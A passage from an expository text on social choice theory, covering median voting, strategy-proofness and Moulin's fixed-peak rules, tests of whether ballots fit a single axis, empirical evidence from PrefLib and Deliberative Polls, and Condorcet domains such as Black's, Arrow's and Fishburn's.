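The median also doesn't depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose two of three councillors have their peak at 2 and would each pay £10 to get it instead of 4, while the third has a peak at 4 and would pay £500 to get that instead of 2. Majority voting chooses 2. If the council chose 4 and the third councillor paid each of the others £100, all three would be better off. Rankings don't record these amounts, so no method that uses only rankings could distinguish this case from one in which the two councillors care far more than the third. The median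 will be a good compromise if the two sides feel about equally strongly, but the proof gives no reason to expect that they do.

### Why nobody gains by misreporting a peak

A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black as the first to show that the median rule, which asks each voter for a peak and chooses the median, is strategy-proof.

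A voter whose peak is to the left of the median can't gain by reporting a different peak. Reporting another peak at or to the left of the median changes nothing. Reporting one further right either changes nothing or moves the median to the right, which the voter likes less because the new median is further from their real peak on the same side. The same argument in reverse covers voters on the right, and a voter whose peak is the median already has their favourite.

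Groups cannot gain by misreporting their peaks either. To move the median to the right, a group must include someone whose real peak is at the median or to its left, and that person prefers the old result to the new one.

The average does not have this property. Suppose five councillors want to spend 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million pounds, any amount is possible, and the council adopts the average of the amounts they report. If all are honest, the result is 3 million. The councillor who wants 4 million can get it by asking for 9 million. If the councillor who wants 2 million then reports zero, the average falls to 3.6 million. Under the median rule, asking for 9 million instead of 4 would leave the result at 3 million.

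The median rule removes the reason to exaggerate but does not penalise exaggeration. In this example, the councillor who claims to want 9 million gets the same outcome as an honest report would give. So even though the rule is strategy-proof, the reported peaks may still be a poor record of what members want.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, if voters can hold any ranking and three or more alternatives can win, the only strategy-proof rules are dictatorships, in which one voter always gets their favourite. The median rule is strategy-proof without being a dictatorship because the fixed axis limits which rankings voters can hold.

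Elkind and colleagues show that choosing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof on any set of profiles that always have one, not only single-peaked ones. They also report a theorem by Campbell and Kelly about the set of all profiles with a Condorcet winner. If the number of voters is odd, choosing that winner is the only strategy-proof rule on this set that is not a dictatorship and lets every alternative win in some profile. On one fixed axis, many other rules meet these conditions. For example, a council could always adopt the smallest budget that any member names. A member who wants a larger budget could change the result only by naming an even smaller amount.

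### Moulin's fixed peaks

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, described all the strategy-proof rules that are both anonymous and efficient. A rule is anonymous if it makes no difference who casts which ballot, and efficient if it never chooses an alternative when every voter prefers another. For N voters on a fixed axis, each such rule adds N − 1 fixed peaks to the voters' own and takes the median. The fixed peaks, often called phantom voters, are chosen before anyone votes.

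Every rule of this kind meets the conditions. To a voter, the fixed peaks are like other people's ballots, so the argument for the ordinary median still applies. The N voters' peaks and the N − 1 fixed peaks total 2N − 1, which is odd, so there is a middle peak even when N is even. Because there are fewer fixed peaks than voters, the result cannot lie below the voters' lowest peak or above their highest.

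The harder part of the theorem is that no other rules meet its conditions. Elkind and colleagues relay an explanation from the economist William Thomson. It starts with extreme profiles, in which every voter's peak is at one end of the axis or the other. If all the peaks are at the same end, an efficient rule must choose that end. For each number of right-end peaks from 1 to N − 1, the rule can choose any alternative, provided that the choice never moves left as this number grows. These N − 1 choices are the fixed peaks, and they leave only one strategy-proof way to extend the rule to all other profiles.

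For the five councillors with peaks at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the rule adds four fixed peaks and selects the fifth of the nine in order. The table shows the results for four choices of the fixed peaks.

| Fixed peaks | All nine peaks in order | Result | How the rule works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, **3**, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | Ordinary median |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, **2**, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 2 | Largest budget that at least four of the five consider no more than their ideal |
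| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, **1**, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | Smallest peak |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, **2**, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Stays at 2 unless all five want more or all five want less |

Only the first of these rules always chooses the Condorcet winner. The others in the table choose 2 or 1, although three of the five councillors prefer 3 to either. Moulin concluded from the theorem that, when preferences are single-peaked along a line, there is little reason to reject the median peak or the related rules with fixed peaks. But one of those related rules gives one frugal member control over the budget, and another leaves the budget unchanged unless the whole council agrees on the direction of change. The theorem is a strong argument for using some kind of median, but it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary median. To justify that choice, a council has to appeal to majority rule itself.

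A council can also place the fixed peaks so that the result stays closer to the average. If budgets range from 0 to 10 million pounds, it can put four fixed peaks at 2, 4, 6 and 8 million. Suppose three of the five councillors want to spend nothing and two want to spend 10 million. The ordinary median is zero, but the nine peaks in order are 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 10, with median 4 million. That is also the average of the councillors' peaks, and no councillor can get a result they prefer by lying. The median and average match exactly only because all the councillors are at the extremes. With peaks at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million, the same rule gives 4 million, while the average is 3 million.

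Fixed peaks can therefore partly make up for the median's failure to reflect strength of feeling, if the rule's designers know roughly how feelings are distributed. In *Optimal Voting Mechanisms on Generalized Single-Peaked Domains*, Rachidi (2025) looked for the rules that produce the most welfare among those that are strategy-proof, anonymous and able to select every alternative. The best rules consist of yes-or-no votes on sets of alternatives, with majority requirements that can vary. The second rule in the table has such a requirement, since a budget increase needs the support of four members out of five.

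*New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects Moulin's fixed peaks to an equivalent description in terms of winning coalitions, the groups of voters large enough to bring about a given result.

Later research removed Moulin's assumption that rules ask voters only for their peaks. Elkind and colleagues report that any strategy-proof rule on the axis that can select every alternative depends only on the peaks, so asking for full rankings would not allow any more such rules. If a rule need not be efficient but still uses only the peaks, N + 1 fixed peaks are allowed instead of N − 1, and these can outvote the real ones. With five councillors and six fixed peaks at 3, the result is always 3, so no councillor can gain by lying.

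The same device can produce a full ranking. Puppe and Slinko add N − 1 fixed rankings from the domain to the N voters' rankings and take the majority relation of all 2N − 1, which is again a single-peaked ranking. If the fixed rankings are all the same, the group ranks any two alternatives as they do unless all N voters rank the two the other way.

There are far fewer strategy-proof rules when the alternatives are sites for something nobody wants nearby, such as a prison. Preferences may then be single-dipped, meaning that each voter has a worst point on the axis and approval rises with distance from it in either direction. These preferences are single-peaked rankings turned upside down, and they also prevent majority cycles. But Elkind and colleagues report that every strategy-proof rule for them has at most two possible results, the two ends of the axis.

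## How well real preferences fit one axis

Library budgets have an obvious order, but candidates and parties often do not. There are much faster ways to find out whether any axis fits a profile than trying every one, which would mean checking 1,814,400 axes for just ten alternatives. Few real profiles fit any axis, so in practice it matters how closely voters come to sharing one, and how much of Black's guarantee still holds when some of them do not.

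### Testing ballots for an axis

Bartholdi and Trick published the first fast test in 1986, as Elkind and colleagues recount. It uses the fact that each voter's top t alternatives must form an unbroken stretch of the axis. The test builds a table with a column for each alternative and a row for each voter and each t, with a 1 under every alternative in that voter's top t and a 0 under the rest. An axis fits every voter exactly when ordering the columns along it puts the ones in each row side by side. Computer scientists already had fast algorithms for finding such an order. With n alternatives and N voters, the table has n²N entries, and the running time grows at the same rate.

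Later methods skip the table and build the axis from its ends inward. Doignon and Falmagne described one in 1994, and Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk made the approach faster in 2008. Since a single-peaked ranking always has an end of the axis in last place, any alternative that some voter ranks last must go at an end. The version that Elkind and colleagues give works as follows:

1. List every alternative that at least one voter ranks last among those not yet placed. If there are three or more, no axis exists.
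2. If there is only one, put it at the left end, remove it from the ballots and repeat. As soon as there are two, put them at opposite ends.
3. From then on, let l and r be the innermost alternatives placed so far on the left and right. Suppose x is last among the rest for some voter. If any voter ranks r above x and x above l, and prefers another unplaced alternative to x, then x must go next to l. On the other side, x would stand between r and that other alternative, and this voter ranks both of them higher. The same rule in reverse can force x to go next to r.
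4. If two alternatives need the same place, or one alternative needs to be in two places, no axis exists. If nothing forces a choice, either side will do.

Elkind and colleagues run this on three voters with the rankings edbca, edcba and decab. The alternatives ranked last are a and b, so they go at the ends of the axis. Among c, d and e, all three voters rank c last. The first voter prefers both b and e to c, so c can't go between them and must go next to a. The other two, d and e, can go in either order, so both a, c, d, e, b and a, c, e, d, b fit all three voters.

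Adding a fourth voter with the ranking edacb rules out every axis. The ends are still a and b, and c is still the next to be placed. The new voter prefers a to c, c to b, and e to c, so c must go next to b. But the first voter's ranking requires c to go next to a. These two voters rank a, b and c in opposite orders while both prefer e to c, which is one of the two kinds of conflict in Ballester and Haeringer's theorem.

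This method's running time grows with nN, the number of entries on the ballots. For 100 voters and ten alternatives, that is 1,000 entries, compared with 10,000 in the table of zeros and ones. No method can do much better, because every method has to read the ballots.

Even when preferences pass the test, more than one axis may fit them. In the example, d and e could go in either order because all the voters put them on top. Whenever every voter ranks some group of alternatives above everything else, reversing that group's stretch of the axis gives another order that fits. Doignon and Falmagne showed that all the possible axes arise from such reversals. We can therefore learn less from ballots about the order voters have in mind when the voters agree more about which alternatives are best.

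Real ballots also tend to have gaps and ties. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) treats such a profile as possibly single-peaked if the ballots can be completed so that they all fit one axis. If voters may leave any comparisons open, checking this is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. But for rankings with ties, the approach with zeros and ones still works in time proportional to n²N.

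PrefLib is the standard public collection of voting data. Elkind and colleagues, citing its curators Mattei and Walsh, report that as of 2017 it contained no single-peaked profiles of complete rankings. But the test is extremely strict for large groups. If each voter independently had a 99 per cent chance of fitting a given axis, the chance that 1,000 voters all fit it would be about 1 in 23,000.

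### When only some voters fit

A single voter whose preferences don't fit the axis can be enough to cause a majority cycle. Feld and Grofman (1986), in *Partial single-peakedness*, show how to construct such a case for any odd number of voters. With 101 voters, for example, 50 might rank the alternatives abc, 50 bca and one cab. Everyone but the last voter is single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, yet a beats b by 51 to 50, b beats c by 100 to 1, and c beats a by 51 to 50.

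This requires a nearly perfect balance between the two large groups, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens. To study the typical case, Niemi (1969), in *Majority Decision-Making with Partial Unidimensionality*, simulated votes on three alternatives in which all rankings were equally likely, and recorded the share of voters who fitted a common axis. The larger this share, the more often there was a majority winner. For any fixed share, a winner also became more likely as the number of voters grew.

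The effect is strong even in small groups. If seven voters rank three alternatives at random, some axis always fits at least five of them. A cycle is impossible when the best axis fits all seven. The chance of a cycle is 5 in 128 (about 4 per cent) when the best axis fits six voters, and 3 in 16 (about 19 per cent) when it fits only five.

Feld and Grofman explain Niemi's result by cancelling opposite ballots. A voter with abc and a voter with cba disagree about every pair of alternatives, so removing both leaves all the majority margins unchanged. The six rankings of three alternatives form three such opposite pairs, so at most three rankings are left after cancelling. A majority cycle can remain only if these three rankings are abc, bca and cab, or their reverses, and none of them is held by more than half of the remaining voters.

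Rowley recounts Condorcet's own example of a cycle among 60 voters, in which 23 ranked the alternatives abc, 17 bca, 2 bac, 10 cab and 8 cba. Cancelling opposite rankings leaves 15 voters with abc, 17 with bca and 8 with cab. These are Condorcet's three rankings, and none has more than 20 of the remaining 40 voters, so the cycle remains. With more than three alternatives, the same condition applies to every set of three.

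Voters who don't fit the axis therefore do no harm if their preferences cancel out. Feld and Grofman imagine a large electorate in which most people rank the alternatives at random, while a small group shares an axis. The random voters roughly cancel out, so the small group's majority ranking becomes the whole electorate's. They also describe an electorate in which nobody is consistent but the news media keep presenting politics from left to right. They argue that if voters are even slightly more likely than not to see each pair of alternatives in that order, a large electorate will choose as if everyone shared it.

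Random rankings cancel only approximately, though. If 10,000 people rank at random, the margin in any one contest will typically be on the order of 100 votes, so the small group needs larger margins to prevail. The assumption of randomness matters more, because real voters who don't fit the main axis may well share another one, and Feld and Grofman concede that several small groups with different axes need not add up to a consistent ranking.

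### How close real rankings come

Niemi's share of voters who fit the best axis is one measure of closeness to single-peakedness. Others count the fewest alternatives to delete, or the fewest swaps of neighbouring alternatives, that would make every ballot fit. Elkind and colleagues report a method that finds the fewest alternatives to delete in time proportional to n³N, but finding the fewest voters to delete or the fewest swaps is NP-complete. The difficulty hardly matters with a handful of alternatives, since a computer can try all 60 axes for five alternatives.

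Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Group-Separable Elections*, used swaps to measure how close PrefLib's elections are to several domains. They took all 3,685 elections with complete rankings of 3 to 15 alternatives and finished the calculation for 3,102 of them, with a limit of one hour each. They then compared how close each election was to a single-peaked profile and to a group-separable one, whose rankings come from a tree of nested groups. Rankings from sports events were mostly closer to group-separable profiles, while rankings from charts were much more often closer to single-peaked ones. Elections from experiments were split roughly evenly between the two.

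An overall percentage would mean little because one dataset supplies 2,710 of the elections. An election can also be far from its nearest domain, so even the result for charts does not show that those rankings nearly fit an axis. The comparison does suggest that what is being ranked matters a good deal. Sports results record performance rather than taste, so there is plausibly no reason for them to decline on either side of a favourite along an axis.

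### Before and after discussion

Discussion might lead voters to share an axis. List, Luskin and colleagues tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), using data from nine Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and invite its members to spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Afterwards, the participants answer the same questions again. Across the nine polls, participants ranked alternatives on 13 issues, with three to five alternatives per issue.

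The measure was Niemi's share. Its minimum is above zero because every ranking fits some of the axes, so at least one axis must fit a fair number of voters. Without ties, the minimum for n alternatives is 2^(n-1)/n!, which is two-thirds for three alternatives, one-third for four and two-fifteenths for five. The table shows six of the 13 issues.

| Issue | Alternatives | Minimum | Share before | Share after |
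|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue between towns, New Haven | 4 | 33.3% | 51.5% | 80.3% |
| Ways to meet electricity needs, Texas (SWEPCO) | 4 | 33.3% | 40.5% | 55.6% |
| Goals for electricity supply, Texas (SWEPCO) | 5 | 13.3% | 23.7% | 36.2% |
| Flights at New Haven airport | 3 | 66.7% | 77.3% | 81.1% |
| Australia's head of state | 3 | 66.7% | 82.8% | 77.6% |
| Future of the British monarchy | 3 | 66.7% | 65.1% | 64.7% |

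The British figures fall below the minimum because some respondents gave ties. Across all 13 issues, the share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points for the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 for the three that had received a moderate amount. It stayed essentially the same for the three prominent issues, the airport and the two constitutional questions.

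List and colleagues expected this pattern because they thought people had already talked a lot about the prominent issues and so had less to gain. The high starting shares for those issues are weak evidence for this explanation, because all three issues had only three alternatives and therefore a high minimum share. Measured from that minimum, the prominent and neglected issues both began about a quarter of the way to a perfect fit. Discussion may have failed to help on the prominent issues for some other reason, such as people's attachment to their existing views.

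The largest gain was on sharing tax revenue. The alternatives ranged from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to state requirements, so they were naturally ordered by degree of compulsion. The electricity policies had no such obvious order, but most of those shares rose too. List and colleagues describe how people might construct an axis in such a case. People learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still, and then each person chooses a point on that scale.

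Participants might instead have copied the rankings of politicians they trusted. To check this, List and colleagues split each sample by how many factual questions people answered correctly at the end, which they could do for ten issues. The share of people whose rankings fit a common axis rose by 15 percentage points among the better informed and by 5 among the rest. This is consistent with the idea that learning produces a common axis, although people who do well on such questions may differ in other ways.

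An index of agreement on first choices fell slightly on average and rose on only four of the 13 issues, so participants did not simply converge on one opinion. On the sharing of tax revenue, their first choices were about as scattered after the weekend as before.

An experiment within the New Haven poll tested whether the briefing papers, rather than the discussion, caused the change. Half of the groups discussed the airport first and half discussed tax revenue first. In both halves, most or all of the gain on tax revenue came while the groups were discussing it. A fifth of the participants still did not fit the best axis on that issue, and almost two-thirds did not on the electricity goals, which had five alternatives.

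### Issues with two peaks

On some issues, voters understand the left-right order but do not have single-peaked preferences on it. Egan (2014), in *Do Something Politics and Double Peaked Policy Preferences*, used specially designed national surveys in the United States to study problems that current policy seems to handle badly. These problems often have credible proposals both to the left and to the right of the status quo. Many Americans want the government to do something, and prefer either proposal to the status quo.

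A voter who prefers both a liberal proposal (l) and a conservative one (c) to the status quo (s) will hold lcs or cls, and both rankings put the middle alternative last. If everyone wanted action, the preferences would still fit an axis with s at one end. But a mixture of views may fit no axis. If equal numbers of voters hold lsc, scl and cls, the first two rankings are single-peaked from left to right, but the third, held by conservatives who would rather have a liberal policy than none, is not. A majority then prefers l to s, s to c, and c to l, which is Condorcet's cycle again.

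Egan found double-peaked preferences less often on issues where people disagree about the goal. They became more common when outside events made the public more worried about a problem. The left-right axis may therefore fit preferences worst when voters most want a decision.

### More than one dimension

Voters may also care about two things at once. Suppose the council sets the budgets for a library and a swimming pool together. Three councillors' ideal budgets, written as (library, pool) in millions of pounds, are (1, 1), (7, 1) and (1, 7). Each prefers whichever proposal is closer to their ideal in straight-line distance on a graph of library spending against pool spending. The council starts from (3, 3) and takes three votes.

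| Current proposal | New proposal | Councillors who prefer the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 0 | First and second |
| 3 and 0 | 1 and 1 | First and third |
| 1 and 1 | 6 and 6 | Second and third |

The council ends up with 6 and 6, although all three councillors prefer the 3 and 3 they started with. A fourth vote could return them to 3 and 3 and complete the cycle. With one budget held fixed, their preferences over the other are single-peaked on the usual axis. They could vote on each budget separately and adopt the medians, 1 and 1, but two of the three prefer 6 and 6.

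In McKelvey's 1976 version of the McKelvey–Schofield theorem, voters judge proposals by distance in a space of two or more dimensions. If every proposal loses to some other, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other, with each new proposal beating the one before it. Whoever controls the agenda could therefore in principle reach any result, even one far outside the range of what voters want. Schofield extended the analysis to more general kinds of preferences in 1978.

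An unbeaten proposal can exist in two dimensions, but only if voters' ideals happen to be balanced around it. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) gives the condition, using a theorem by Plott that predates McKelvey's. In the simplest case, with an odd number of voters who all have different ideals, the proposal must be one voter's ideal, and the other voters' ideals must pair off on exactly opposite sides of it. Moving one of them slightly will usually destroy the balance, whereas on a line there is always a median.

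Faliszewski and colleagues simulated how far rankings depart from a single axis as dimensions are added. They placed 96 voters and eight alternatives at random and had each voter rank the alternatives by distance. On a line, every ranking fits the axis. In two dimensions, the nearest single-peaked profile was an average of 2.8 swaps per voter away, rising to 3.6 in three dimensions and 4.3 in five. The average for random rankings was 7.0 swaps, and two rankings of eight alternatives can differ by at most 28.

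Real electorates may still need only a few dimensions. According to Elkind and colleagues, Sui and others found that two sets of Irish ballots were close to single-peaked in two dimensions if each voter could leave out a few alternatives. This describes the ballots compactly, but Black's guarantee does not apply because single-peakedness in two dimensions does not rule out cycles.

### Is an axis a fair approximation?

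Feld and Grofman think it "totally unreasonable" to expect every voter's preferences to be single-peaked, but they still use a single axis to explain why politics is stable. They think theorists became too pessimistic by assuming that all rankings are equally likely. Researchers who look for cycles in real decisions seldom find them, and a weak shared ordering among millions of voters would be enough to explain this.

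However, the rarity of cycles is weak evidence that preferences fit one axis. With three voters and three alternatives, most profiles that fit no axis also have no cycle. Feld and Grofman's condition allows a consistent majority ranking even when voters share no axis, so we cannot determine from a lack of cycles which explanation is right. List and colleagues also acknowledge that not everyone accepts that cycles are rare.

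Another test of an approximation is whether it keeps the original winner. Faliszewski and colleagues replaced simulated elections with the nearest single-peaked ones and checked whether at least one original winner still won. Under the voting rules they tested, this happened at least half the time, and more often when the original rankings had more structure. For plurality voting, single-peaked replacements did better than any of the group-separable kinds. This level of accuracy may be enough for a rough picture of an electorate, but probably not for choosing a voting rule.

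The political scientist William Riker, who doubted that majority decisions mean much, accepted in 1982 that debate could give voters a common view of an issue and so prevent cycles. He expected this only on "issues of minor importance". The Deliberative Polls partly support him, since discussion helped only where an issue had received little or moderate attention. List and colleagues reply that attention is different from importance, and that many important issues get little attention until something goes wrong. But Egan's double peaks also become more common when something goes wrong. When a neglected problem suddenly becomes urgent, discussion may bring voters closer to a shared axis, while alarm may lead more of them to rank the status quo last. Neither study shows which effect is stronger.

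## Black's domain among the domains that prevent cycles

A common axis is one of several ways to rule out majority cycles. In 1966, Amartya Sen published a condition that covers every domain that prevents them. Some of these domains allow more rankings than Black's and some allow fewer, and for several there is also a plausible reason why voters would have such preferences.

### Sen's condition

Deleting all but three alternatives from a ranking leaves its suborder on those three. A domain satisfies a never condition on three alternatives if one particular alternative of the three never comes first in the suborders of the domain's rankings, never comes second, or never comes last. Sen showed that a domain is a Condorcet domain exactly when it satisfies at least one never condition on every set of three alternatives. Puppe and Slinko also credit Ward, who published an equivalent condition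 in 1965.

For the proof, we divide the six rankings of a, b and c into two groups:

- abc, bca and cab
- acb, cba and bac

Suppose an odd number of voters produce a cycle in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. More than half of them prefer a to b and more than half prefer b to c, so at least one voter has both preferences and ranks them abc. In the same way, at least one voter ranks them bca and at least one ranks them cab. This cycle therefore occurs only if voters hold all three rankings in the group that contains abc, and the opposite cycle occurs only if they hold all three in the group that contains acb. Conversely, three voters who hold the three different rankings of either group produce a cycle. A domain on three alternatives thus prevents cycles exactly when it leaves out at least one ranking from each group, so it contains at most four of the six rankings.

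Leaving out one ranking from each group is the same as imposing a never condition. For example, requiring that b never come last excludes cab from one group and acb from the other. There are nine never conditions, because each of the three alternatives can be barred from each of the three places. Each condition excludes a different pair of rankings, one from each group, and there are only nine such pairs. With more than three alternatives, it is enough to check each set of three, because every longer cycle contains a cycle of three.

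The table shows what remains when the rule applies to b.

| Rule | Rankings that remain | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| b never last | abc, bac, bca, cba | Single-peaked, with b in the middle of the axis |
| b never first | abc, acb, cab, cba | Single-dipped, with b in the middle of the axis |
| b never second | acb, cab, bac, bca | Group-separable, with b on one side and a and c on the other |

For any three alternatives, no ranking in Black's domain puts the one in the middle on the axis last among the three, so the domain satisfies Sen's condition. It also follows from this condition that Black's domain is a maximal Condorcet domain. Restricted to any three alternatives, the domain contains all four single-peaked rankings of them. Any ranking outside the domain puts the middle alternative last in some set of three, so adding it would give that set a fifth suborder and make a cycle possible.

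With four or more alternatives, the never conditions for different sets of three must be compatible. Suppose a never comes last among a, b and c, b never comes last among a, b and d, c never comes last among a, c and d, and d never comes last among b, c and d. Then none of the four can come last overall, so no ranking satisfies all the conditions.

Other combinations leave very few rankings. For example, abcd, bdac, cadb and dcba form a maximal Condorcet domain, so adding any of the other 20 rankings would make a cycle possible. Puppe and Slinko report that maximal Condorcet domains with only four rankings exist for every number of alternatives from four up.

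In 2018, Tobias Dittrich used a computer to find all the maximal Condorcet domains on four alternatives. There are 18 types, ignoring differences that come only from renaming the alternatives or reversing every ranking. One type has four rankings, two have seven, fourteen (including Black's) have eight, and one has nine. For five alternatives, Dittrich found 688 types.

### Relatives of Black's domain

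In the single-dipped domain, which suits votes on where to put a prison, the middle alternative of any three on the axis is never ranked first among those three. On the axis a, b, c, d, one such ranking is adbc, with c lowest.

In a group-separable domain, voters divide the alternatives into nested groups. Suppose parties a and b form a left-wing bloc and c and d form a right-wing bloc. Each voter prefers one whole bloc to the other and ranks the two parties within each bloc in either order. Voters who prefer the left can rank the parties abcd, abdc, bacd or badc, and those who prefer the right can rank them cdab, cdba, dcab or dcba. Each of the four parties comes last in some of these rankings, so no single axis fits this domain.

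We build larger group-separable domains the same way, by splitting groups in two until every alternative is alone, which takes n − 1 splits. At each split, a voter can rank either part above the other, so there are again 2^(n-1) rankings. For any three alternatives, one separates from the other two before those two separate from each other, so no voter ranks it between them. Every set of three therefore satisfies a never-middle condition.

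Single-crossing domains depend on an order of voters rather than of alternatives. A domain is single-crossing if its rankings can be put in a sequence along which each pair of alternatives changes order at most once. In an example Puppe and Slinko take from a 1977 paper by Roberts, voters are ordered by income and choose between tax rates, and voters with lower incomes prefer higher rates. Ranking budgets by their distance from an ideal amount also gives a single-crossing domain, because each pair of budgets changes order once as the ideal amount increases.

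With an odd number of single-crossing voters, the middle voter's whole ranking is the majority ranking. If that voter prefers x to y, so does everyone on at least one side of them in the sequence, and together they form a majority. Black's domain does not guarantee that any voter holds the majority ranking. The five councillors with different ideal library budgets had the majority ranking 32415, which none of them held.

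A single-crossing domain can contain at most n(n-1)/2 + 1 rankings. For four alternatives the maximum is seven, as in the sequence abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, bdca, dbca, dcba, where each ranking differs from the one before it by a swap of two neighbours. This is a maximal Condorcet domain, but it is not single-peaked, because abcd and dcba together fit only the axis a, b, c, d, and dbca does not fit that axis.

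Peter Fishburn devised another kind of domain in the 1990s while looking for large ones. We number the alternatives along an axis and look at the middle one of each set of three. If its number is even, voters never rank it last of the three, and if its number is odd, they never rank it first. (Swapping "even" and "odd" gives a similar domain.) With a, b, c and d numbered from 1 to 4, b is never last among a, b and c or among a, b and d, and c is never first among a, c and d or among b, c and d. This allows nine rankings: abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, bdac, bdca, dbac, dbca and dcba. Black's domain allows one fewer, but it is hard to think of a reason why voters would follow Fishburn's rule.

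### Arrow's single-peaked domains

In Arrow's single-peaked domains, each set of three alternatives still has one that never comes last, but each set can in effect have its own axis, so these alternatives need not be the middle ones on a common axis.

Suppose the council is choosing between library budgets a, c and d, of one, three and four million pounds, and an offer b from a donor who would pay for everything. The councillors' preferences over the budgets are single-peaked, so they rank the three in the order acd, cad, cda or dca. Everyone likes the donor's offer and ranks it first or second. Inserting b into either place gives eight rankings:

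| Order of the budgets | b first | b second |
|---|---|---|
| acd | bacd | abcd |
| cad | bcad | cbad |
| cda | bcda | cbda |
| dca | bdca | dbca |

Budget c never comes last among a, c and d, and b never comes last in any set of three that includes it, so Sen's condition rules out cycles. But no axis fits all eight rankings, because the councillors with abcd and dbca rank a, c and d in opposite orders and both prefer b to c. This is one of the two kinds of conflict in Ballester and Haeringer's theorem. Arrow's condition excludes only the other kind, in which three voters each rank a different one of three alternatives last.

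Six of these eight rankings also belong to Black's domain on the axis a, b, c, d. The other two, bdca and dbca, replace cdba and dcba. So the condition is weaker than Black's, but it allows no more rankings.

An Arrow's single-peaked domain on n alternatives contains at most 2^(n-1) rankings. At most two alternatives can come last overall, because if three could, each would come last among the three in some ranking, which the never-bottom condition forbids. Once we fix the last alternative, the same argument applies to the rest, so there are at most two choices at each of n − 1 steps. Raynaud found this limit in 1981, and Slinko proved in 2019 that every maximal domain of this kind reaches it.

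In Black's domain, when a voter ranks alternatives from the bottom up, the two choices at each step are the ends of what remains of the axis. In Arrow's domains, the two choices can depend on which alternatives the voter has already ranked. In the donor example, a voter who ranks a last must rank c or d second to last, whereas the axis a, b, c, d would require b or d.

The number of types of maximal Arrow's single-peaked domain grows quickly, even if we ignore the names of the alternatives:

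| Alternatives | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types | 1 | 2 | 6 | 40 | 560 | 17,024 | 1,066,496 |

Markström and colleagues used a computer search to find the number for nine alternatives and confirm the earlier counts. For each n, only one type is Black's. Markström and colleagues also show that 17,024 of the types for nine alternatives have an alternative that always comes first or second, like the donor's offer. We can construct each of these from one of the 17,024 types for eight alternatives by inserting a new alternative in the top two places.

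In Black's domain on seven alternatives, each alternative can take any of the top four places. No maximal Arrow's domain on seven alternatives has more top places open to every alternative, although 80 of the other 559 types have the same number. In general, the highest possible number for n alternatives is n/2 + 1, with n/2 rounded down.

Every maximal Arrow's domain has two alternatives that can be ranked last, and exactly two rankings that start with one of them and end with the other. In Black's domain, these two rankings are the axis read from each end, and they determine the rest of the domain. Liversidge shows that two such rankings do not always determine a maximal Arrow's domain. With six alternatives, the rankings sabcdf and fabcds belong to more than one. The rankings of a, b, c and d in the middle can form either Black's domain or the type in the donor example, and the resulting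 domains share 28 of their 32 rankings.

### What distinguishes Black's domain

With so many domains that prevent cycles, we might ask why economists and political scientists so often choose Black's. Puppe gives an answer based on three conditions:

- Voters' opinions form a connected whole, so we can get from any ranking in the domain to any other by swapping neighbouring alternatives, without leaving the domain.
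- Every alternative is the favourite in at least one ranking.
- The domain contains two completely opposite rankings.

Puppe proved that every Condorcet domain that meets these three conditions is single-peaked on one axis. Black's domain is therefore the only maximal Condorcet domain that meets them.

The proof takes one of the two opposite rankings as the axis. Suppose x, y and z stand in that order on it. By swapping neighbours, we can get from this ranking to its opposite without leaving the domain, and on the way xyz has to turn into zyx. There are two direct routes:

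- xyz, yxz, yzx, zyx
- xyz, xzy, zxy, zyx

The domain must contain all four rankings on one of these routes. It can't contain any others, because a Condorcet domain can contain at most four of the six rankings of any three alternatives. If the domain followed the route through xzy, y would never come first among the three, so it could not be anyone's favourite. The domain must therefore follow the route through yxz, where y never comes last. This holds for every set of three, so all the rankings are single-peaked on the axis.

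The domains on four alternatives show why each condition is necessary.

| Domain | Rankings | Connected by swaps | Every alternative a favourite | Opposite rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black's | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arrow's, with the donor's offer | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group-separable, with two blocs | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Single-crossing, as above | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fishburn | 9 | Yes | No | Yes |

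In the group-separable example, no series of swaps leads from a left-wing voter's ranking to a right-wing voter's, because the first swap of parties from different blocs would put a party from one bloc among those of the other, which the domain does not allow. In the single-crossing and Fishburn examples, no voter ranks c first. If we drop the requirement that the domain prevent cycles, the set of all 24 rankings meets the three conditions.

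Puppe and Slinko report Slinko's result that, without the requirement for opposite rankings, the maximal Condorcet domains that meet the other requirements are exactly the maximal Arrow's single-peaked domains. Of these, only Black's domain contains a pair of opposite rankings.

Puppe calls the theorem a conditional defence of single-peakedness, since it does not show that real voters meet the conditions. The requirement that every alternative be someone's favourite is natural, because a proposal usually has at least one person behind it. The other two conditions are more debatable. Voters who think in terms of left-wing and right-wing blocs have understandable preferences that swaps do not connect, and a council may have an option that everyone likes too much for completely opposite rankings to occur. The theorem is most useful for showing what a researcher has to give up to use a different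 domain.

### How many rankings a domain can contain

One reason to look for large Condorcet domains is to let voters choose from as many rankings as possible while still preventing cycles. In the 1970s, the largest known examples for n alternatives had 2^(n-1) rankings, the same number as Black's domain. In 1978, R. C. Johnson conjectured that this was the maximum.

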